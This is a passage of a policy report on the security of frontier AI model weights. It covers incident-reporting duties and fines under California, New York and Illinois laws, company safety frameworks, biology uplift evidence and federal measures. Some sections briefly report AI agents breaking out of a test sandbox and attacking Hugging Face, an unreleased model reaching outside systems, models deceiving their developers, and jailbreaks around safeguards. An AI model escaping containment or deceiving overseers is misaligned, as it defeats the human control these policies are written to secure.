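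All three laws also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the exfiltration provision, a theft is not a critical safety incident until someone has been injured. If no one has been, that provision does not trigger the 24-hour rule, even when the stolen model is about to help someone make a weapon.

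The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have expected SB 53 to cover more incidents. In its September 2025 analysis of the bill, the committee gave an example of what developers would have to report to law enforcement: the discovery that their model had helped develop a bioweapon. That discovery doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident unless the weapon had already caused harm.

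Even a required report may contain little detail about the theft. The developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The state forms must also record whether the incident involved internal use. None of the laws expressly requires the developer to explain how the thieves got in or which other systems they reached. The reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymized, aggregated information from them, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. State officials can choose whether to pass a report to the federal government.

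### Why California added the injury condition

An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to report stolen weights whether or not anyone was hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 version gave a developer 15 days to tell the Attorney General about any unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a foundation model's weights. The committee proposed adding the 24-hour rule, which would have required developers to report a life-threatening theft urgently, before it hurt anyone.

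The bill included the harm condition by 5 September. In its analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the condition among changes made "to address opposition concerns" and says it narrows some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The committee gives no policy reason for leaving out thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. It also says the reporting system is meant to catch potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which is hard to do if the first report comes after an injury.

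There is a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opened a file the day after their permission expired, and an office that received hundreds of such reports might overlook a serious one. An injury is also easier to recognize than an increase in risk, especially in the first days after a break-in, when the developer may not know what the thieves took.

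These arguments support limiting which incidents developers must report, but they don't explain why the Legislature chose injury as the condition. It chose a different condition for models that deceive their developers. In July that category had no risk or harm condition either, but by September it required a materially increased catastrophic risk. Applied to access to weights, the same test would have excluded the engineer with the expired permission and still covered the foreign intelligence service. It would have required more judgment from developers, but they already have to make that judgment when a model deceives them.

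New York may be able to close part of the gap without a new statute. DIGIT has the power to consider additional reporting requirements, which could plausibly include a separate report on thefts that have injured nobody.

### How the authorities might find out anyway

SB 53 has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which applies only to its whistleblower rules. It covers any foundation model and includes exfiltration that results in death, bodily injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property." The theft in this case would qualify if copying weights causes a loss of property. The developer still has its copy, but it has lost exclusive possession of something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

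This definition helps determine which employees the whistleblower rules protect, but it doesn't require the company to report anything. The engineer who discovered the theft would probably be protected, and could report it to the Attorney General as a danger to the public, though the company might object that the danger came from the thief's activities and not its own.

California's law protects reports of danger and of violations, whether or not an incident has happened, and property loss can be enough under the whistleblower definition, without an injury or death. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* therefore overstates the problem when it criticizes the September changes for protecting reports about only four types of incident, three of which require an injury or death that has already occurred. The criticism that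 too few employees qualify is stronger. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow", and that definition might exclude a researcher who overheard colleagues discussing the theft.

A developer's own framework could also create a duty to report. The framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the developer promised in it to tell the government about every theft of weights, it would have to do so even when nobody was hurt, but it could choose not to make that promise. Staying silent about a theft doesn't by itself violate the ban on false statements, but assuring the public that the weights were safe probably would.

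### What the developer could be fined

A developer does not violate any of the five texts merely by having its weights stolen. The enacted laws let the attorney general seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Illinois adds a penalty for failing to have an audit.

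Developer A could therefore be fined for never building the storage it promised, but it could have been fined for that before the theft. A court might see the theft as evidence that the violation was severe and impose a larger fine, but the maximum would stay the same. Developer B kept its more modest promise, so it would owe no fine under these laws.

The maximum fines below are for a model whose training used $200 million of computing power.

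| Text | First violation | Later violation | First fine as a share of computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $20 million | $60 million | 10% |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | $10 million | $30 million | 5% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.5% |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million | $3 million | 0.5% |
| SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | 0.5% |

SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the fine for later violations at 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill valued computing power at the average market price of renting it, so a company could not have lowered its maximum fine by training on its own cheaper chips.

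These percentage fines applied only to violations in 2026 or later that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or that constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If B's access controls were not reasonable protection against a foreign intelligence service, B would have violated SB 1047's security duty. That violation would arguably have caused the theft of B's own property, exposing B to the $20 million fine before anyone was hurt. B could have replied that the clause was about models used to steal from other people. Even if the violation did not meet these conditions, the Attorney General could have sought damages or a court order.

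The first text of the RAISE Act had no such preconditions, but it would not have required a security protocol from a developer that had not deployed a model. If that developer's weights were stolen, the most likely ground for a fine of up to $10 million would have been failing to report the theft.

It is unclear how courts will count violations under the enacted laws. A missing storage system might count as one violation or as a new one every day. New York and Illinois set a fine of $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, which suggests that their legislatures would have specified daily fines for framework violations if they had wanted them.

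Suppose that in 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply, A breaks its storage promise, falsely tells the public that the storage is running, and then fails to report a theft that has led to an injury. If each counts as one violation, A could owe up to $3 million in California, and up to $7 million in each of New York and Illinois if the courts there treat the second and third violations as subsequent ones. The total of $17 million is less than SB 1047's maximum for a single first violation involving the same model.

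A million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to these fines. None of the enacted laws sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

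## How do developers tie weapons capability to weight security in their own frameworks?

SB 53 covers a model's danger and its security separately. The second item of a large frontier developer's framework describes the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the seventh describes how it secures unreleased weights. The third item connects the thresholds to "mitigations", which could include better security. But the law doesn't require a developer to guard a model's weights more closely after finding that the model can help with a weapon. The New York and Illinois laws also leave that choice to each company.

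Several companies had already tied weapons capability to weight security in voluntary policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises certain protections once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that these policies served as a foundation for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The legislatures kept the parts of the policies but left out the rule that a model's abilities determine which protections it gets.

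### Voluntary policies and legal frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one voluntary framework and one written to comply with the law. Anthropic outlined its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out tiers of dangerous capability and covers the protection of weights, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains, in Anthropic's words, "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI (2026) published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

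SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, so a promise made only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The Attorney General could act if a voluntary policy misled the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but probably couldn't fine the company under SB 53 just for abandoning the policy.

The table shows the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, and in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

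| Threshold | What the model can do | Security the company attaches to it | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | "ASL-3" protections, first used in May 2025 | The 2025 standard excluded foreign governments' targeted attacks and the most dangerous insiders |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could rival COVID-19 in their effects | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Company plan names none; its advice to the industry covers well-resourced attackers |
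| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Give novices meaningful help in creating known chemical or biological threats | None specific to the tier; one list of measures for unreleased weights | Insiders; no mention of foreign governments |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process with no human involved | Same list | Same |

Both companies measure a model's help against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from slipping as AI improves. If each new model were compared only with its competitors, small improvements could take the whole industry past a dangerous level without any company crossing a threshold. The enacted laws address the same problem by not letting a developer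 cite another foundation model as a public source of the information.

### Anthropic raises its security in May 2025

Anthropic's policy used to sort protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and before May 2025 its models ran under ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's most recent model at the time, did not require ASL-3, but that the company had started preparing for it because it expected that upcoming models might. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model could give a novice dangerous help with a weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

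That order was sensible because a company can't take back stolen weights if later tests show that the model was dangerous, and building better security takes much longer than running a test.

ASL-3 had two parts, one to prevent misuse of the public product and one to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic's page of policy changes still includes the plans for the second part that it published in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Engineers would no longer have standing access to the weights. They would get temporary access only after giving a reason, getting another employee's approval and using a physical security key. Researchers would work through tools that never touched the files directly. The company would also plant fake model weights on its network, so that opening them would reveal an intrusion, and search its offices for hidden listening devices. Anthropic described these plans as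 non-binding, but they are much more specific about weight security than a promise of "appropriate controls".

Another ASL-3 measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, the limit would give the security team time to notice a theft. Copying a two-terabyte model at ten megabytes a second, for example, would take more than two days. A thief could still take hard drives out of the building, or send the files in small pieces over several months.

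### The attackers ASL-3 left out

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard clearly defined which attackers were in scope. The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not foreign governments' hacking programs that specifically targeted the company.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. Until then, the only insiders it had expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a foreign government. It would not have covered, for example, an engineer who knew the company's systems deeply and wanted to sell the weights.

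Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. At this threshold, it was concerned that many people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the weights.

The argument doesn't show that disloyal engineers add almost nothing to the risk. One thief can give a model to large numbers of people by posting it online. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it learns about it, but not a copy on somebody else's computer. If jailbreaks really are much more common, the argument does support spending more on preventing them than on catching disloyal engineers.

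SB 53's security item mentions "internal or external parties", so a compliant framework has to address insiders in some way, though probably not all of them. A developer would be describing its practices accurately if it described its protections against ordinary employees and said they would not stop a trained spy.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment. It has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second column unilaterally.

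The effect on weight security is clearest at the higher weapons threshold. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately funded foreign government develop CBRN weapons, and crossing it would have required better protections than ASL-3. Under version 3.4, a model that crosses the threshold for novel weapons requires protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. Anthropic could therefore build a much more dangerous model and keep its promise without improving its security. It would also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. The column for the industry calls for security at roughly level 4 on the scale of the research institute RAND, good enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

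Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, those others set the pace and the developer that paused can no longer do research at the frontier. This is a reasonable objection to pausing unilaterally, but it applies less well to securing weights. A developer can improve its security and keep selling its models, although strict controls do slow researchers down. Still, the value of one company's security depends partly on everyone else's, because a thief who can't get into Anthropic may be able to steal an equally capable model from a competitor.

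The 2026 policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must describe its security measures and discuss how well they work. It must also track and report any departures from that description. By April 2026 it had started what it calls "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers. The policy lists these projects under automated research, meaning AI that can do the work of the company's own scientists, and a weapons threshold alone does not lead to them. The same is true of the policy's strongest advice on insiders, which is that not even the chief executive should be able to get around the rules on using a model.

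Anthropic had also loosened its commitments before the rewrite. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

Any such threshold also depends on tests that give enough warning. Without them, a model may cross the higher threshold unnoticed while its weights remain for months on servers designed to keep out less capable attackers.

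### OpenAI's link is in its voluntary document

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI says it won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High in biology and chemistry triggers security controls, but it needs safeguards against misuse only if OpenAI releases it to outsiders. Requiring security before release is right because a model can be stolen before it is released. The post also notes that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond at Critical.

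In June 2025, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold and listed security controls among its preparations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI started work on security before it was certain that the work was necessary.

The legal document ties weapons capability to weight security less closely. It describes the CBRN tiers in one chapter and security in another, and a model that moves up a tier doesn't automatically get better protection for its weights. OpenAI promises safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk" and won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, but that promise mainly controls deployment. The assessment process applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. A model that OpenAI trained and stored without using might get the standard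 protections without anyone having to decide its tier.

The standard protections are at least fairly specific. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and requires more than one person to approve access. It screens and trains its staff, hires outsiders to test its defenses, and runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments with limited outside connections. Developer B's ordinary access controls would fall short of this. Because OpenAI calls the document its frontier AI framework under SB 53, California could fine it for storing the weights unencrypted.

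Specific promises are also easier to compare with events. OpenAI published its promise to run models in sandboxes with restricted connections "by default" less than two months before its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That doesn't prove OpenAI broke the promise, because models can escape a sandbox and "by default" allows exceptions. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was tightening its sandboxes and network access after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind and was preparing a new Preparedness Framework. It therefore made its biggest recent security improvement in response to its models' hacking ability, but the improvement should also help protect the weights of a model that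 is good at biology.

OpenAI's legal document also describes catastrophe a little differently from SB 53. It refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage, while SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths. OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so it may not mean to exclude an attack that seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody. But an employee using the document as a guide could easily overlook such an attack.

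### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind connects capability and security more directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra precautions. The February 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) added a recommended security level for each one, to show where theft of the weights would matter most.

For CBRN weapons, that version concerned models that could help groups with low or medium resources. It recommended a fairly modest level of security, partly because such groups probably could not steal the weights. This resembles Anthropic's reasoning about insiders and has a similar weakness, because the group that uses a model may not be the group that stole it. A poorly funded terrorist organization could buy the weights from a skilled criminal or download them after a leak.

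Google DeepMind has since tightened its framework. In September 2025, it said that it applied security measures before a model reached a critical level. On 17 April 2026, it introduced "tracked" capability levels in certain domains and a stricter standard called Security Level 2+. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called both changes improvements, but described the new governance section as thin and said the company still relied on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

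Meta's framework of February 2025 tied a model's protection to how much it would help someone carry out a particular attack. If the help was significant, Meta would limit access to a core research team and protect the model against hacking and theft. If the model would uniquely enable the attack, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a few experts, and secure the model as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Because security had to be only commercially practicable, Meta could decide that protecting its most dangerous model properly would cost too much.

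xAI was more open about the limits of its security. Its August 2025 framework aimed to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor", which leaves out foreign governments. Its main test for releasing a model was whether the model answered fewer than one in twenty of the restricted questions put to it. Both companies have updated their frameworks since then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

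### How much do the models help?

The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

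This study is much better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise that California's lawmakers relied on, because it had a comparison group and its participants did physical work. It also fits the suspicion that a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a useful amount of help. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Combining these tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results therefore suggest that a huge effect on novices is unlikely, but they are compatible with AI slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

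The models in the trial belong to the same generation as Claude Opus 4. The result suggests that Anthropic's precaution in May 2025 may have preceded the danger, as a precaution should. It is much weaker evidence about the models that companies have released since. Repeating the trial with current models would be more useful than arguing further about the old ones.

The evidence on newer models comes mainly from the companies and is easy to overinterpret. A company may treat a model as having crossed a threshold only because its tests could not show otherwise. OpenAI says it has done this "even in the absence of direct evidence". Such a decision is a reason to protect the model's weights, but it doesn't measure how many more people could make a weapon with the model. A judgment that a model falls below a threshold doesn't prove that the model is safe, either. In February 2026, when discussing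 its threshold for AI research, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out a capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The trial also provides little evidence about how much a model would help the thieves most likely to succeed. A foreign intelligence service that can break into a leading AI company can give the weights to trained scientists with a laboratory, who can do the basic tasks that most participants failed. A model helps these scientists only if it saves them time or suggests something they would not have thought of. Anthropic's higher threshold and OpenAI's Tier 3 both deal with help for experts, so a trial of novices can't settle whether a model has reached either.

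The danger is therefore plausible but poorly measured. That is enough to justify strong security for the most capable models, because theft cannot be undone and models are improving faster than anyone can run laboratory trials. It would give weaker support to a rule that assumed every frontier model could help an amateur start an epidemic.

### Testing the model a thief would have

Suppose a company's chatbot refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous questions. That result is useful for assessing the public product, but it is of little use for assessing a stolen copy, because a thief can train the refusals away. A model could score excellently on a test like xAI's, which counts how often a model answers restricted questions, and still be extremely dangerous if stolen.

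To learn how much harm a stolen model could do, a developer has to test a version that doesn't refuse requests and try hard to bring out its full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may fail at a question on the first attempt and succeed on the tenth, or do much better with a search tool and more time to reason. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum for what the model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

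In an October 2024 update, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. In the same update, it stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the threshold, because the science wasn't good enough to determine how large the margin should be. It now requires its tests to match the effort it expects from a real attacker. That is the right principle, but a thief who keeps a copy of the weights for five years can use elicitation methods invented after the tests.

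Testing a model without safeguards can overstate the danger of the public product. It can also overstate the danger of theft, because running a stolen frontier model takes expensive hardware and some skill. Someone who can't follow a laboratory protocol probably can't run the model either, and would have to wait for the thief to offer it as a service or for somebody to make a smaller copy. Developers therefore need separate results from the safeguarded model, to measure what the public can do today, and from the unsafeguarded one, to measure the capability that could be stolen.

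SB 53 doesn't require a framework to say which version of a model the developer tested. A developer can state its thresholds under the framework's second item, test only the public version against them, and describe its weight security under the seventh item without assessing what a stolen copy could do.

### What outside reviewers think

The reviewers' standards are generally higher than the law's. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria for good risk management and found that they fell short. A low score doesn't mean a framework violates SB 53, because the law doesn't require a developer's approach to be good.

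The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that the frameworks of all five companies had become fuller as legal deadlines approached, but had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. SB 53 requires a framework to cover thresholds, the use of third parties and internal governance, but it doesn't require a number, an audit or a named person who can stop a release. The institute considered Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and welcomed its commitments to third-party audits.

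A threshold without numbers is hard to enforce. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly" help someone, and OpenAI's Tier 2 on whether the help is "meaningful". Two honest scientists could disagree about the same results. If a company decided that the help was not significant and left the weights under weaker protection, the Attorney General would have trouble proving that it had broken its framework. A test score set in advance would be easier to enforce, though the test might turn out to be a poor one.

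Outsiders also lack reliable ways to check leading developers' claims about safety and security, according to Brundage (2026), a report by researchers from many organizations. OpenAI cites outside certifications and attempted break-ins by hired testers. These are better evidence than the company's word alone, but they concern its security in general and don't show whether a particular model's weights are safe from a particular kind of attacker.

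Anthropic has promised a full outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review in other cases, but crossing a weapons threshold doesn't require one. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review could confirm that the company published everything it promised about its security without determining whether the security would stop a thief.

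## What does the federal government require for weight security?

As of December 2026, no federal rule requires AI developers in general to secure their model weights. A company can take on that duty by signing a contract with a federal agency, and export law restricts where it may send weights. But a developer with no government customers could keep its most dangerous model on an ordinary office server without breaking any federal AI rule. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models is voluntary for developers. Two earlier federal measures came closer to requiring developers to secure their weights, but both have ended.

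### The October 2023 order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's first example was a model that substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its other examples were models that enabled powerful cyberattacks or could evade human control.

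That definition settled two questions the state laws leave open. Its criteria included how much a model would help amateurs. It also covered models with safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous ability, which is the right approach when the concern is theft.

Until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed conditions, companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. CSIS traces the states' computing thresholds to this order, but no state copied the lower threshold for biological models.

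Companies had to tell the government who owned and held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The order set no minimum for the measures, so developer B could have complied by reporting that it used passwords and a list of approved engineers. The advantage over a redacted public framework was that federal officials could have confidentially compared several companies' defenses and identified the weakest.

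In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The January 2025 export rule

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. According to its Federal Register abstract, the rule also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and that exporters would need authorization to send such models' weights to many countries. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with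 American technology. It did not cover open models, since anyone could already download them.

An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export controlled weights without a license. Most companies covered by the state laws are American, so the license requirement would often not have affected them.

The security conditions applied mainly to data centers. Commerce could approve an operator in advance as a "validated end user", which made it easier for that operator to receive chips. The approval came with baseline security obligations, which were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. These obligations could have protected weights stored at an approved site abroad, but they didn't cover a developer's own servers in California.

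An export rule is a poor tool for preventing theft in any case, because it regulates what the exporter chooses to send. If a foreign intelligence service copies weights from a developer in San Francisco, the developer may have been careless, but it hasn't exported anything in the ordinary sense.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, Commerce announced the rule's rescission and told enforcement staff not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded from that date. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only begun the rescission process and that the rule "remains legally in effect". It also concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which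 Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

Commerce has formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The newsletter describes an exemption for American-based firms in five countries. This matches Morrison Foerster's summary of the interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the repeal was probably part of that rule. Even if the repeal left out the entry on weights, developers would have a duty only when they exported them.

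The November rule, which covers chips and servers, requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It does not protect weights from theft, but it may make a stolen model harder to run, since renting chips in a third country was one way for a thief to get access to them.

### The order Trump postponed

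Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws without human help, led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. President Trump canceled the signing of an order planned for 21 May 2026, telling reporters that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, PBS reported. He signed a revised version on 2 June. Both versions made it voluntary for developers to submit models before public release. The draft would have asked for them up to 90 days ahead, and the final order shortened the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

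Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section establishing this process authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

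The test does not cover biological or chemical weapons. A model that could guide a novice through growing a virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even though the weapons provisions in the state laws describe that kind of model.

The order makes "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" protections conditions of the government's access to a developer's model. These protections are probably meant to secure the model while officials examine it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order does not address how the developer should secure its own copy.

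The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Any terms the framework may contain on protecting weights would bind only the companies that accept them, and outsiders could not check compliance.

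### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration used compulsory powers against Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company in a letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or give any foreign person access to them, including its foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

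On 26 June, Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. It ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

The letter's legal basis was weak as applied to chatbot users and stronger as applied to access to weights. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay expresses doubt that answering a user's question releases anything, because the user never sees the weights, source code or network design, but it accepts that an employee's direct access to the weights probably is a release. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was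 not an export.

Commerce could therefore write a narrower letter forbidding a developer to let foreign nationals open a model's files without a license, which would be easier to defend in court. Fewer people could then copy the weights. But nationality is a crude way to decide who gets access, because citizens also sell secrets and many of the engineers who build a company's defenses may be foreign. A license requirement also wouldn't make the developer encrypt the files or watch for unusual transfers.

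### Export law, testing and advice

Without the Diffusion Rule, no entry on Commerce's control list names model weights. Some general prohibitions still apply to unlisted technology. A developer may not send it to an embargoed country without a license, for example, or export it knowing that the recipient will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. These rules would prohibit a developer from selling its weights to a foreign weapons program, but they don't require it to protect the weights from hackers working for that program.

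The Commerce Department also tests models under agreements with their developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CSIS. Before models are publicly released, the center examines what they can do, including whether they pose national security risks. A test could show that a model would be dangerous if stolen, but it doesn't measure how well the company protects the weights. No law requires the company to improve its security after a bad result.

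The White House has also recognized the risk of theft, first in the voluntary commitments that companies made in 2023. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says the country must prevent its advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". It recommends that federal agencies work with leading developers to protect their systems from hackers and insiders, but it places no requirements on the developers themselves.

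### What a government contract can add

A federal agency can require more of its suppliers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, covers AI in national security. It tells defense and intelligence agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means" to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change one without federal approval. It also calls for rigorous testing and security measures to keep AI systems confidential and intact.

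The memorandum mainly addresses whether a system will work in wartime, but its definitions could support contract clauses on weight security. They cover the protection of AI, including the models themselves, "from design through deployment". A contract could therefore set security terms for the developer's training servers as well as for the delivered copy. That would make sense because, if the military's model shares its weights with a commercial product, an adversary who steals the commercial copy has much the same model.

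To the extent the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also ordered officials to write, by early October, baseline AI security practices for the "national security enterprise", which it defines as government departments and agencies. It offers federal help in protecting the most advanced AI only to "willing" companies.

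Congress has also used procurement, directing the Defense Department in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. Defense contract terms already require companies that hold certain sensitive military information to follow a federal security standard and report hacks within 72 hours. A commercial model's weights don't ordinarily count as that kind of information, so a company can keep them on a separate network that the terms don't cover.

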